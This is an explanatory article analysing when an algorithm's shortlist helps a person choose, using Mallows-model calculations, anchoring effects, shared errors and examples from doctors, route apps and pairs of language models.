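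The doctor does choose better from it. Once the doctor's own top k is fixed, the order within it is again a Mallows ranking with the same φ, now of k items. If x1 is on the list, the doctor therefore puts it first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−φ) + … + exp(−φ(k − 1))),

whichever other items are there. When the program supplies the list, this probability is only a minimum. The doctor reaches exactly that figure when the list is x1 to xk, and does better when the program has skipped an item and included one from further down, because x1 is easier to tell apart from a distant rival.

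With three options and φ = 1, the only list with a gap that still includes x1 is the one with x1 and x3. A doctor choosing between these two picks x1 84.4% of the time if the program made the list, but 73.1% of the time if the doctor made it. A doctor who shortlists x3 over x2 has already overrated x3, and repeats the mistake in the final choice. When the program overrates x3, the doctor has no particular reason to share its error. The program shows x1 and x3 in 24.5% of cases, so the 11.3-point difference adds 2.8 points overall, which is the entire uplift.

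A shortlist can raise accuracy more when there are more options. With four options at φ = 1, each party alone is right 64.4% of the time. A shortlist of three raises this to 66.4%, and a shortlist of two raises it to 68.3%. With ten options, a shortlist of two raises accuracy from 63.2% to 67.9%. These gains, all calculated from the Mallows model, are modest. With three options, the gain is at most 2.8 percentage points at any φ, because parties who are nearly guessing can't help each other and parties who are nearly perfect have little left to correct.

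Besides top-item recovery, Lemma 6 covers a person who values several of the best items, provided the algorithm puts those items in the same places. The pair is then more likely than the person alone to pick one of the top two, the top three and so on, so the person gains no matter how the values decrease from one item to the next. The algorithm may order the items that are worth nothing to the person differently. The step that matches the two lists set by set does need both parties to share the whole order, but the claim still holds because Song and colleagues show separately that disagreement about worthless items can only help the person.

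For random utility models, the evidence comes from simulation rather than proof. In the first version of their paper, Donahue and colleagues gave the best of five items a value of 0.5 and the other four a value of 0.1, and let the algorithm and the human see these values with normally distributed errors of equal size. With shortlists of two, three or four items, the two together chose the best item more often than either did alone. But because the other four items had equal values, the simulation did not include a second-best item that was harder to rule out than the rest.

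### When one party is more accurate

A doctor and a program will seldom have exactly the same accuracy. For three options and a shortlist of two, a formula gives their joint accuracy at any combination of φ values. In this formula, a is exp(−φ) for the algorithm and h is exp(−φ) for the person. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means greater accuracy.

The program leaves out x3, x2 or x1 with probabilities in the ratio 1 : a : a². The doctor then faces a choice between x1 and whichever rival is still on the list. They rank x1 above x2 with probability 1 / (1 + h), and x1 above x3 with probability (1 + 2h) / [(1 + h)(1 + h + h²)]. Multiplying each list's probability by the doctor's chance of picking x1 from it, and adding up, gives

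joint accuracy = [1 + h + h² + a(1 + 2h)] / [(1 + h)(1 + h + h²)(1 + a + a²)].

Alone, the person is right with probability 1 / (1 + h + h²) and the algorithm with probability 1 / (1 + a + a²). Comparing these with the joint accuracy and cancelling common terms leaves two conditions:

- The pair beats the person when h² + ah > a²(1 + h).
- The pair beats the algorithm when a(1 + 2h) > h(1 + h + h²).

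For a doctor with φ = 1, both conditions hold when the program's φ is between about 0.74 and 1.14. The next table shows the results for this doctor, who is right 66.5% of the time when working alone, with increasingly accurate programs. The differences are in percentage points.

| Program's φ | Program alone | Joint accuracy | Against the doctor alone | Against the program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
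| 0.5 | 50.6% | 63.0% | −3.6 | +12.3 |
| 0.74 | 58.7% | 66.5% | 0 | +7.8 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| 1.14 | 70.4% | 70.4% | +3.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 73.3% | +6.7 | −13.4 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 73.5% | +6.9 | −21.6 |
| Perfect | 100% | 73.1% | +6.6 | −26.9 |

A program that is somewhat less accurate than the doctor can still help. At φ = 0.8, for example, it is right only 60.6% of the time, but the doctor does better with its shortlist than without it. For complementarity, the program can be up to nearly 8 points less accurate than the doctor, but only up to about 4 points more accurate.

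Donahue and colleagues prove the same asymmetry in two lemmas. Lemma 2 shows that when the person is more accurate, the pair beats both parties as long as the person's φ is no more than 1.3 times the algorithm's and no more than 0.3 above it. For the doctor with φ = 1, this guarantees complementarity down to a program φ of 0.77, close to the exact limit of 0.74. Lemma 3 covers the case where the algorithm is more accurate. For people with φ up to 1, it guarantees complementarity only while the algorithm's φ is within 1% of the person's. For algorithms with φ of at least 1, it rules out complementarity once the algorithm's φ is 0.15 or more above the person's. The proof of Lemma 3 uses a margin of 10% instead of 1%, which is also correct.

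The contrast is starker under the exact conditions than in the lemmas. The algorithm's permitted lead in φ is at most 0.144, reached when the person's φ is almost exactly 1. For more accurate people, it shrinks towards zero, while the person's permitted lead grows from 0.26 at φ = 1 towards a limit of about 0.48.

| Person's φ | Person alone | Range of the algorithm's φ for complementarity | The same range as solo accuracy |
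|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 0.35 to 0.61 | 45.5% to 54.5% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.74 to 1.14 | 58.7% to 70.4% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 1.61 to 2.10 | 80.7% to 87.9% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 2.55 to 3.04 | 92.3% to 95.2% |

A doctor who is right 95% of the time can become more accurate with help from a program that is right 93% of the time. But a program rarely gains from the help of a less accurate doctor. If this doctor makes the final choice from the top two options of a program that is right 95.5% of the time, the result is less accurate than the program alone.

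### Why the person's accuracy matters more

Suppose one party has φ = 1 and the other, less accurate, has φ = 0.5. The pair is right 63.0% of the time if the person is more accurate and 58.5% if the algorithm is. The 4.5-point difference comes only from whether the more accurate party draws up the list or chooses from it.

Lemma 4 of Donahue and colleagues generalises this, but both versions of their paper print its inequality the wrong way round. As printed, the lemma gives the higher joint accuracy to the pair in which the algorithm has the larger φ. Their own explanation, and the last line of their proof, give it to the pair in which the person does. The formula settles the matter. Subtracting the joint accuracy with the roles exchanged from the joint accuracy as it stands leaves

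(a − h)(1 + ah) / [(1 + a)(1 + a + a²)(1 + h)(1 + h + h²)],

which is positive when a is larger than h, that is, when the person is the more accurate party.

If the program and the doctor both start at φ = 0.5, the pair is right 53.0% of the time. Raising the doctor to φ = 1 adds 10.0 points, compared with 5.5 for raising the program to φ = 1. The program's accuracy affects joint accuracy mainly through coverage, which is how often the shortlist includes x1. A program with φ = 1 includes x1 in 91.0% of its shortlists of two, so a better program can add at most 9 points of coverage. The doctor's accuracy affects how often the doctor picks x1 in all the cases where the shortlist includes it.

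Good choosers don't necessarily gain the most from a shortlist. In the pair that reaches 63.0%, the doctor is right 66.5% of the time alone, so the weak program's shortlist makes them worse. In the pair that reaches 58.5%, the doctor is right only 50.6% of the time alone and gains 7.8 points. The person's skill affects the pair's accuracy more than the algorithm's does, but whether the person should use the shortlist at all depends on the algorithm's skill.

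The mathematics also applies when the human draws up the list and the algorithm chooses from it. Donahue and colleagues note that the two parties could even be a pair of recommendation algorithms or successive committees. Suppose a program is right 66.5% of the time alone and a doctor 60.6%. If the program draws up the shortlist and the doctor chooses from it, they are right 65.3% of the time, which is worse than the program alone. If the doctor instead rules out one of the three diagnoses and the program picks from the other two, they are right 67.2% of the time, which is better than either alone. Many hospitals couldn't accept that arrangement, since the program would make the final choice. But where the order is open, in the model it is better for the more accurate party to go second.

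### An algorithm far ahead of the person

A perfect program always shows the doctor x1 and x2. The doctor with φ = 1 ranks those two correctly 73.1% of the time, so joint accuracy is 73.1%. In the other 26.9% of cases, the doctor picks x2 even though the program correctly ranked x1 first. An unordered shortlist omits the program's ranking of the two finalists, which is the most valuable information the program has.

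This doctor does best with a program that is slightly imperfect. Joint accuracy peaks at about 73.5%, when the program's φ is about 2.6 and it is right 92.6% of the time alone. Such a program almost never leaves out x1, and it occasionally shows x3 in place of x2, which makes the doctor's choice easier. Donahue and colleagues describe joint accuracy as strictly increasing in the accuracy of both parties, but by their own formula this holds for the person and fails for very accurate algorithms. The peak is less than half a percentage point above joint accuracy with a perfect program, so in practice the doctor's accuracy stops improving once the program is right about 85% of the time.

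Showing more options lowers the highest accuracy the doctor can reach with help. With ten possible diagnoses, the same doctor working alone is right 63.2% of the time. A perfect program that shows two diagnoses raises this to 73.1%, but one that shows three raises it only to 66.5%, because the third diagnosis gives the doctor another wrong option without making the list more likely to include the right one.

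Under other assumptions about noise, the doctor and the program can differ more in accuracy and still achieve complementarity, up to a point. If both follow the Plackett-Luce model with values of 2, 1 and 0, a doctor who is right 66.5% of the time achieves complementarity with programs whose solo accuracy is between about 51% and 74%, compared with 59% to 70% in the Mallows model. Having more options also allows a larger difference. In the Mallows model with ten options and a shortlist of two, a doctor who is right 63.2% of the time can improve on a program that is right up to 70.5% of the time, a gap of 7 points instead of 4.

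Donahue and colleagues simulated ten options and a shortlist of two in a random utility model with normally distributed errors, varying the size of each party's errors. Complementarity occurred at every level of equal accuracy they plotted and, as in the Mallows model, extended further on the side where the person was more accurate. In the first version of the paper, they also report that the region of complementarity was largest when both parties were very noisy. These results come from a plot for one choice of n and k, so they support the general pattern but don't show where the limits lie in other settings.

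Even the more favorable assumptions allow a lead of only 7 or 8 points. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time and a doctor 66.5% of the time. In the three-option Mallows model, choosing from the program's top two raises the doctor's accuracy to 73.5%. A study comparing doctors with and without the shortlist would find a gain of 6.9 points, and its researchers might reasonably call the tool a success. But accuracy would be another 21.6 points higher if the hospital used the program's first choice. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI also did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although few of those experiments used shortlists.

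When an algorithm is far more accurate than a person, a shortlist makes sense only if the person has to make the choice. Even then, improving the algorithm further adds almost nothing. With a perfect algorithm, raising the doctor's φ from 1 to 1.5 increases joint accuracy from 73.1% to 81.8%, so money is better spent on training the doctor than on improving the algorithm.

The case for involving the doctor would be stronger if the doctor and the algorithm were good at different things. The calculation gives each a single φ, which treats every patient as equally hard, but an algorithm that is far more accurate on average may be less accurate than the doctor on some recognisable group of patients. If a hospital could identify that group, learning to defer would do better than giving everyone a shortlist. The calculation also assumes independent errors. If the doctor and the algorithm tend to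 be wrong about the same patients, the doctor corrects fewer of the algorithm's mistakes, and the pair could be less accurate than the algorithm alone even when the algorithm is only slightly better than the doctor.

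## Shared errors and anchoring on the algorithm's order

So far the doctor and the program have made their mistakes independently. Now suppose they always produce the same ranking. The doctor's first choice is then also the program's, so it is always on the shortlist and the doctor picks it. The pair is therefore right exactly as often as the doctor alone, which is 66.5% of the time in the three-option example.

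If the two rankings match for 40% of patients and are independent for the rest, the uplift is 60% of the 2.8 points, or 1.7 points. This kind of overlap reduces the uplift but can't make it negative.

The shortlist doesn't change the choice when the doctor and the program put the same diagnosis first, even if the rest of their rankings differ. The pair picks that diagnosis, right or wrong. At φ = 1, two independent parties agree on the first diagnosis for 51.1% of patients, with both right for 44.3% and both making the same mistake for 6.8%. Every gain and loss comes from the other 48.9%. Of the 8.8 points of gains, 6.4 come from patients for whom the program ranked x1 first and the doctor didn't. The other 2.4 come from patients for whom neither ranked x1 first and the shortlist happened to remove the doctor's mistake.

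Campagner and colleagues prove a related result for a person and an AI who each give a yes-or-no answer, assuming that when they agree, their shared answer is final. The pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if, when they disagree, the person is right more than half the time in cases where the final answer sides with the person, and the AI is right more than half the time in cases where the final answer sides with the AI.

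### A person who starts from the program's order

The two rankings can also resemble each other because the person has seen the program's ranking. This is called anchoring, and it harms accuracy more than shared information does.

In the ordinary Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with each inversion, counted against the true order. Donahue and colleagues model an anchored person by counting inversions against two orders at once:

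distance = (1 − w) × inversions against the true order + w × inversions against the program's order.

The probability of a ranking is then proportional to exp(−φ × distance). At w = 0 the person ranks independently. At w = 1 the person treats the program's ranking as the truth and adds random errors to it, without using their own knowledge of the patient. For values in between, each order counts in proportion to its weight. If the program ranks the diagnoses x2, x1, x3 and w = 0.5, a doctor with φ = 1 puts x1 above x2 half the time, compared with 73.1% of the time at w = 0.

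Their Theorem 2 covers w = 1. If the program shows at least two items but not all of them, the pair finds x1 less often than the program alone. This holds for any number of items and for any accuracy of the person or the program.

The three-option example shows why. A fully anchored doctor with φ = 1 picks the program's first choice from a shortlist of two 73.1% of the time, and its second choice 26.9% of the time. The program's first choice is right for 66.5% of patients and its second for 24.5%, so joint accuracy is

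73.1% × 66.5% + 26.9% × 24.5% = 55.2%.

That is 11.3 points worse than either party alone, and 14.1 points worse than the pair with independent rankings.

The same reasoning works for a longer list. A fully anchored doctor picks the program's first, second or third choice with probabilities that do not depend on which diagnosis is correct. Joint accuracy is therefore an average of how often each of the program's choices is right. The first is right most often, so any average that includes the others is lower than the first choice's accuracy. Donahue and colleagues prove the theorem differently, with the swapping argument they also use for equal accuracy.

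A doctor who copied the program's order perfectly would be as accurate as the program. Noise lowers the doctor's accuracy because it causes random departures from that order. An independent doctor also departs from the program's first choice, but more often when that choice is wrong.

Under full anchoring, the doctor's φ measures only how faithfully they copy the program's order, not their skill at diagnosis. Increasing φ from 1 to 3 raises the pair's accuracy from 55.2% to 64.5%, still below the program's 66.5% alone.

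Theorem 2 rules out complementarity but still allows uplift. Suppose a doctor is right 50.6% of the time alone (φ = 0.5) and a program is right 86.7% of the time (φ = 2). If the doctor is fully anchored and chooses from the program's top two, the doctor is right 58.4% of the time, which is 7.8 points better than the doctor alone but 28 points worse than the program alone.

### Partial anchoring and the length of the list

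Few people would ignore everything they know about a patient, so values of w between 0 and 1 matter more in practice. The table shows the model's results for the three-option example with a shortlist of two.

| Weight on the program's order (w) | Joint accuracy | Against the doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | +2.8 |
| 0.25 | 66.1% | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 62.4% | −4.1 |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | −8.0 |
| 1 | 55.2% | −11.3 |

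The uplift disappears at a weight of about 0.22. The whole decline comes from patients for whom the program's order contains a mistake. When the program's order is entirely correct, the two orders in the formula are the same, so the weight makes no difference.

Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five items and two equally accurate parties, using the same five weights and every list length from one to five. Each plotted point averages ten runs of 50,000 simulated decisions. Complementarity never occurred at w = 1. At lower weights, it occurred when the weight was small, the list was short, or both. They conclude that with anchoring it may be best to show fewer items, possibly only one, in which case the algorithm makes the decision.

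For full anchoring, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy falls as the list gets longer. With five options and φ = 1, the program alone is right 63.6% of the time. A fully anchored doctor is right 52.8% of the time with two options on the list, 48.8% with three, 47.4% with four and 46.8% with all five. Accuracy falls because each added option is one the program ranked lower, and the doctor sometimes picks it for no good reason. An independent doctor choosing from the same program's top two would be right 68.0% of the time. An anchored doctor shown all five options has still seen the program's order, so this differs from choosing without the program.

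In the random utility model, an anchored person perceives each item's value as a mixture of its true value and the value that belongs to the rank the algorithm gave it. If the three values are 2, 1 and 0 and the algorithm ranks x1 second, a fully anchored person sees x1 as worth 1, plus the usual error. Simulations with this model gave the same broad pattern. In the Plackett-Luce version of the three-option example, full anchoring lowers joint accuracy from 72.9% to 56.2%.

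These results depend on the debatable assumption that the two weights add up to one, so the more attention a doctor pays to the program's order, the less they use their own skill. Oddly, a doctor choosing from a perfect program's ordered top two picks the right one 73.1% of the time, the same as without the order, even though a sensible doctor would become more confident in x1 after seeing a reliable program put it first.

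Suppose instead that the doctor keeps full weight on what they know and adds the program's order, also at full weight, as a second source of evidence. The distance is then the sum of the two inversion counts, and joint accuracy in the example is 72.5%, compared with 69.3% from an unordered list. So in the model, substituting the program's order for one's own judgment is harmful, but merely seeing the order need not be. Whether to hide the order depends on whether people tend to replace their judgment with it or add it to what they know.

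### How people treat an ordered list

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that found people favour items near the top of search results. In the paper's own experiment, when the order was random, people favoured early positions more than language-model agents did.

In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. But the order within the lists was not randomised, so the sixteenth recommendation may have been worse.

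People may not favor the first option on multiple-choice questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that when answers were in random order, people chose the first in 20.9% of 1,618 responses, below the 25% expected by chance. On one other set of questions they chose it 38.2% of the time, but there the first answer was always correct. Four exam answers are probably more like a diagnostic shortlist than a page of search results is, because people can easily read all four before choosing.

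Shuffling the list protects a doctor who would otherwise anchor on the program's order, but it lowers accuracy if the doctor sometimes takes the first item without thinking. Suppose the doctor does this in 10% of cases with a list of two, and otherwise chooses independently. If the list is in the program's order, the first item is right 66.5% of the time, and joint accuracy falls only from 69.3% to 69.0%. If the order is random, the first item is right only 45.5% of the time, and joint accuracy falls to 66.9%. Once the doctor takes the first item without thinking in more than about 12% of cases, a random order wipes out the uplift.

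### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have the doctor commit to a judgment before seeing the shortlist. The doctor could write down a ranking of the possible diagnoses, then choose the highest-ranked one that appears on the list. The program's order can't anchor this ranking, because the doctor makes it before seeing the list. But this method requires considering every option, which isn't possible for a manager who has 500 applications and time for ten.

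Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The studies used single AI answers rather than shortlists, and five of the seven simulated the AI, but they still show how often doctors abandon a correct judgment. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Study | Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor switched | Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched |
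|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 9% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 14% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 10% | 81% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 15% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 15% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 22% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 36% | 77% |

A doctor who relied entirely on the AI (w = 1) would follow it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In all seven studies, doctors followed it more often when it was right, so full anchoring describes them poorly. They still abandoned between 9% and 36% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

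Doctors' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all seven studies, but more accurate than the AI's in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when doctors overruled it they were wrong more often than right. The reanalysed data come only from doctors who judged before seeing the AI's answer, so they can't show whether judging first helped.

### When both make the same mistake

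Judging first does not prevent mistakes that the doctor and the program make for the same reason, such as misleading symptoms. The seven studies give a rough idea of how common these mistakes are. If errors were independent, the share of cases in which both were wrong would equal the doctors' error rate times the program's. For colorectal lesions, that would mean 663 joint errors in 10,580 judgments, but there were 1,371. Joint errors exceeded the expected number by 14% to 142% in five of the other studies and matched it only in the smallest study, which covered spinal X-rays.

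Researchers designed the errors of the simulated AIs, so the clearest evidence comes from the two real systems, for X-rays and colorectal lesions. Their results conflict. In the colorectal study, 21 doctors judged the same 504 video clips, so each AI mistake counts many times. Some of the excess shared errors must come from clips that are hard for anyone.

The effect of shared mistakes on a shortlist's benefit depends on how badly the symptoms mislead. Suppose that for some patients the right diagnosis, x1, looks second most plausible to both the doctor and the program, behind x2. Their rankings then vary around the order x2, x1, x3, and at φ = 1 each is right 24.5% of the time alone. With a shortlist of two, the pair is also right 24.5% of the time. If x1 looks least plausible to both, each is right 9.0% of the time alone and the pair only 6.2%. This loss of 2.8 points is as large as the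 gain for ordinary patients, so the shortlist would still help overall unless such patients were as common as ordinary ones. By comparison, an anchoring weight of 0.25 would erase the gain.

Now suppose the symptoms mislead the doctor and the program in different ways. The doctor's underlying order is x2, x1, x3 and the program's is x3, x1, x2. Each alone is still right 24.5% of the time, but together they are right 51.1% of the time. The program usually removes x2, which the doctor wrongly puts first, and the doctor usually ranks x1 above x3, which the program wrongly puts first.

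Shahkar, Song and colleagues prove a general version in *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*. If each party's underlying order places the same number of wrong items above x1, and no wrong item is above x1 in both orders, the pair beats both parties alone. The proof assumes that the two are equally noisy, and for the Mallows model it needs some further mild conditions. The numbers of wrong items above x1 have to match. In the example, if the program's underlying order is correct and only the doctor is misled by x2, the pair is right 35.8% of the time, which is 11 points better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone, at 66.5%.

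### Whether people and AI make opposite errors

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study the same issue for estimates of a quantity, such as the effect of an experiment. The decision-maker has their own estimate and an AI's, but doesn't know how closely the AI's estimate tracks the true value. If the decision-maker did know, they could benefit from any information in the AI's estimate that their own lacked.

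Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule that improves on their own estimate however good or bad the AI turns out to be, within the limits they consider plausible. Byun and Wilder construct one. The person works out what AI estimate their own estimate would lead them to expect, looks at how far the actual one differs, and moves a small step in that direction. The rule is guaranteed to help if the AI's estimate has some minimum connection with the truth and the two sets of errors are unrelated or opposed. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee requires

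shared error < AI's connection with the truth × share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise.

The right-hand side is smaller when the person is more accurate, so an expert whose errors resemble the AI's may have no safe way to use it.

They then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench correlation may be high partly because of the questions, since any two cautious forecasters will both be far off when an unlikely event happens.

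They also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's, such as asking it to correct for human mistakes or to take a contrarian view. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, made the correlation negative (−0.338). It made the AI's own forecasts less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. These results suggest that opposite errors are rare by default and hard to produce by prompting, though they come from forecasts rather than choices from a list.

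### Pairs of language models

The chooser can also be a language model. Shahkar and colleagues tested six open models that still made plenty of mistakes on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. In each pair, one model kept the three of four answers to which it gave the highest probabilities, and the other chose from those. The researchers simulated this using the probabilities that each model gave the answers.

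When a model chose from its own shortlist, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every subject, usually upwards. The theory predicts that choosing from the shortlist helps on questions where the model ranks the right answer first or second. Across models and subjects, the share of such questions correlated at 0.89 with the share on which the shortlist helped.

For pairs of different models, the researchers first looked only at questions where both models gave the right answer similar probabilities, within 10 percentage points. Pairs tended to gain when both models ranked the right answer first or when they ranked different wrong answers first, and to lose when both ranked the same wrong answer first. The example of the doctor and the two kinds of misleading symptoms shows the same pattern.

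Over all questions, most pairs of models did worse than the better model alone. The exceptions tended to be pairs with similar accuracy in which the more accurate model made the final choice, as the three-option formula predicts. When two models make different mistakes, pairing them helps on those questions, but it doesn't make up for a large gap in accuracy.

In actual use, the order of the list can sway a model too. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that language models recommended a hotel 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often when it appeared in one of the later four places than when it came first. Order had little effect on most models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first option in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when it had little else to go on. In a choice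 between two, taking the first option blindly in one case out of eight would produce a rate of 56.3%. With a randomly ordered shortlist, that much blind choosing would be just enough to erase the uplift in the three-option example.

Competition may also make models more alike. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, consider a user who picks an AI model for each task by the logit rule, and so sometimes picks a worse one. Improving a weaker model can then leave the user worse off. If two models are worth 2 and 0 on a task and β = 1, the user gets 1.76 on average. Raising the weaker one to 0.5 lowers the average to 1.73, because the user picks it more often.

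Users do best when different models specialise in different tasks. But Donahue and Raghavan show that developers who care only about how often users pick their model have reason to make it resemble the others. They propose rewarding a model for the quality of its answers as well as for how often users choose it, which gives developers more reason to specialise.

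## Algorithms that rank by different preferences

An algorithm may rank films or routes differently from the person choosing among them. Song and colleagues find that some kinds of disagreement make a shortlist more useful.

The paper opens with an invented example in which Alice chooses among three routes. She prefers x1 to x2 and x2 to x3, but 10% of the time she mistakenly ranks x2 first, so choosing alone she takes her best route 90% of the time. Google Maps always ranks the routes x1, x3, x2 and shows her the top two. She never confuses x1 with x3, so she now takes x1 every time. If the app had ranked the routes in her true order of preference, it would have shown her x1 and x2, and she would still have been right only 90% of the time.

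### Misalignment and noise

Noise is the random error in a ranking, while misalignment is a difference between the two parties' underlying orders. In the example, Alice's ranking is noisy, and the app's ranking has no noise but is misaligned with hers. Better traffic data would reduce an app's noise, but if the app ranks routes by travel time and Alice cares about scenery, the misalignment would remain.

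Here the person's underlying order is correct by definition, because it is the order of their own preferences. Unlike the doctors misled by a patient's symptoms, whose underlying order was wrong, Alice can misjudge a route only because of noise.

### Which disagreements help

Suppose a person with φ = 1 chooses among three routes, so they are right 66.5% of the time alone. An app with φ = 1 shows them two of the routes. The app's underlying order can take six forms, and the Mallows model gives these results:

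| App's underlying order | App leaves out x1 | Joint accuracy | Against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 | 9.0% | 74.0% | +7.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 (aligned) | 9.0% | 69.3% | +2.8 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 24.5% | 62.7% | −3.8 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 24.5% | 56.2% | −10.3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 66.5% | 27.2% | −39.3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 66.5% | 25.5% | −41.0 |

The best app is a misaligned one. With the aligned app, the largest group of remaining errors came from cases in which the person ranked the routes x2, x1, x3 and the app removed x3, so the person still chose x2. An app centred on x1, x3, x2 usually removes x2, and so corrects this mistake in 11.9% of all cases, compared with 4.4% for the aligned app. It corrects fewer of the cases in which the person puts x3 first (1.6%, compared with 4.4%), but those are rare. Both apps leave out x1 equally often, so the losses stay at 6.0 points.

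Song and colleagues generalise this in their Lemma 1. Take two algorithms that are identical except that the first has xi above xj in its underlying order and the second has them the other way round. The person prefers xi. With the second algorithm, the person picks xi less often and every other item at least as often. The argument goes like this:

1. Shortlists that contain both xi and xj, or neither, are equally likely under the two algorithms.
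2. The other shortlists come in pairs that differ only in whether xi or xj is on them. The first algorithm shows the version with xi more often, and the second shows the version with xj more often, by the same margin.
3. Any third item on the shortlist is easier to pick when its rival is xj, because the person is less likely to rank xj above it. The person therefore picks the third item more often with the second algorithm.

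In the three-route example, swapping x2 and x3 in the app's order lowers the person's chance of picking x2 from 24.5% to 13.2%. The chance of picking x3 rises from 6.2% to 12.8%, and the chance of picking x1 from 69.3% to 74.0%.

Theorem 1 follows from the lemma. If xi and xj are both worthless to the person, the swap makes only a worthless pick rarer, so it helps. If xi is the person's best item, every pick that replaces it is worse, so the swap hurts. The theorem also covers the Plackett-Luce model, under which the swap in the example raises joint accuracy from 72.9% to 79.7%.

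Applying Theorem 1 repeatedly gives the best and worst algorithms for a person who values only x1. According to Theorem 2, the best underlying order puts x1 first and then the other items in reverse, from xn up to x2. This fills the rest of the shortlist with items the person will easily reject. The worst order runs from x2 to xn and puts x1 last.

The reversed algorithm's advantage grows with the number of options. With four options and a shortlist of two, joint accuracy is 77.7% with the reversed algorithm and 68.3% with the aligned one. With ten options, the figures are 86.3% and 67.9%. The reversed algorithm includes x1 in 86.5% of its shortlists, so the person almost always picks x1 when it is there.

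A designer can't get this benefit by showing the first and last choices of an aligned algorithm's ranking. In the three-route example, that gives a joint accuracy of 61.0%, which is worse than the person alone. When an aligned app fails to put x1 first, it usually puts it second, and this rule drops the second choice. The reversed algorithm also tends to put x1 second when it makes a mistake, but it shows its second choice. Its advantage depends on a different underlying order, which is harder to arrange than displaying the same ranking differently.

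### When the second-best item is worth something

These results assume that only x1 has value. If x2 takes 5 minutes longer than x1 and x3 takes 20 minutes longer, a person choosing alone loses 3.0 minutes on average compared with always taking x1. With the aligned app they lose 2.5 minutes, and with the app centred on x1, x3, x2 they lose 3.2. The misaligned app still leads to x1 most often, but when the person misses x1 they often end up on x3, the slowest route.

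For three options and a shortlist of two, there is an exact condition for when the swap helps. Put the value of x1 at 1 and the value of x3 at 0. Swapping x2 and x3 helps if the value of x2 is below

1 − P(person ranks x3 above x1) / P(person ranks x2 above x1).

The algorithm's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition, as long as it is better than guessing. The person's accuracy matters a lot:

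| Person's φ | Person alone | Swap helps if x2 is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.90 |

A very noisy person is almost as likely to choose x3 over x1 as to choose x2 over x1. Replacing x2 with x3 then does little to help them find x1, and makes their mistakes worse. A very accurate person hardly ever chooses x3 over x1, so pairing x1 with x3 does almost no harm.

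Song and colleagues find the same two conditions for any number of items. Their Lemma 2, for a shortlist of two, guarantees that a swap hurts if the value gap between x1 and xi is small enough compared with the gap between xi and xj. The first gap can be larger if the person is noisier. Misalignment thus hurts when the person is very noisy or when the swapped items are both nearly as good as the best. (The printed lemma uses the number of places between xi and xj, but its proof uses the difference in their values.) For the person with φ = 1, the lemma applies only once x2 is worth at least 0.63, although the swap already hurts above 0.42.

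Lemma 3 shows that a swap helps if some item is worth much more than both swapped items, the person is reasonably accurate, and the swapped items are far enough apart in the person's order. The paper's example has four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to a person with φ = 1. Each of two algorithms shows two of the top three items in its own underlying order, and shows its top two more often than any other pair. The aligned algorithm orders the items x1, x2, x3, x4, and the misaligned one orders them x1, x3, x2, x4. The lemma guarantees that the misaligned algorithm is better if x1 is worth at least about 32 times as much as x2, and here it is worth 50 times as much. An exact calculation with the other items' values unchanged shows that 1.7 times would be enough.

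The example compares the two algorithms with each other but not with the person choosing alone. Song and colleagues don't specify how often each pair appears, so suppose the top two appear half the time and the other two pairs a quarter of the time each. The person then averages 65.0 alone, 61.1 with the misaligned algorithm and 58.4 with the aligned one. Both algorithms lower the average because they leave out x1 a quarter of the time. The misaligned algorithm helps only when the top two appear more than 58% of the time, and the aligned one only above 72%.

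In a simulation with four items, Song and colleagues varied how steeply value falls from one item to the next, with φ = 0.5 for both parties. When the items were almost equally valuable, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. With a moderate decline, the aligned algorithm was best. When nearly all the value lay in x1, the algorithm that ranked the items x1, x4, x3, x2 was best, as Theorem 2 predicts. But its lead over the aligned algorithm was small. The lead is 3.3 points at this accuracy if only x1 counts.

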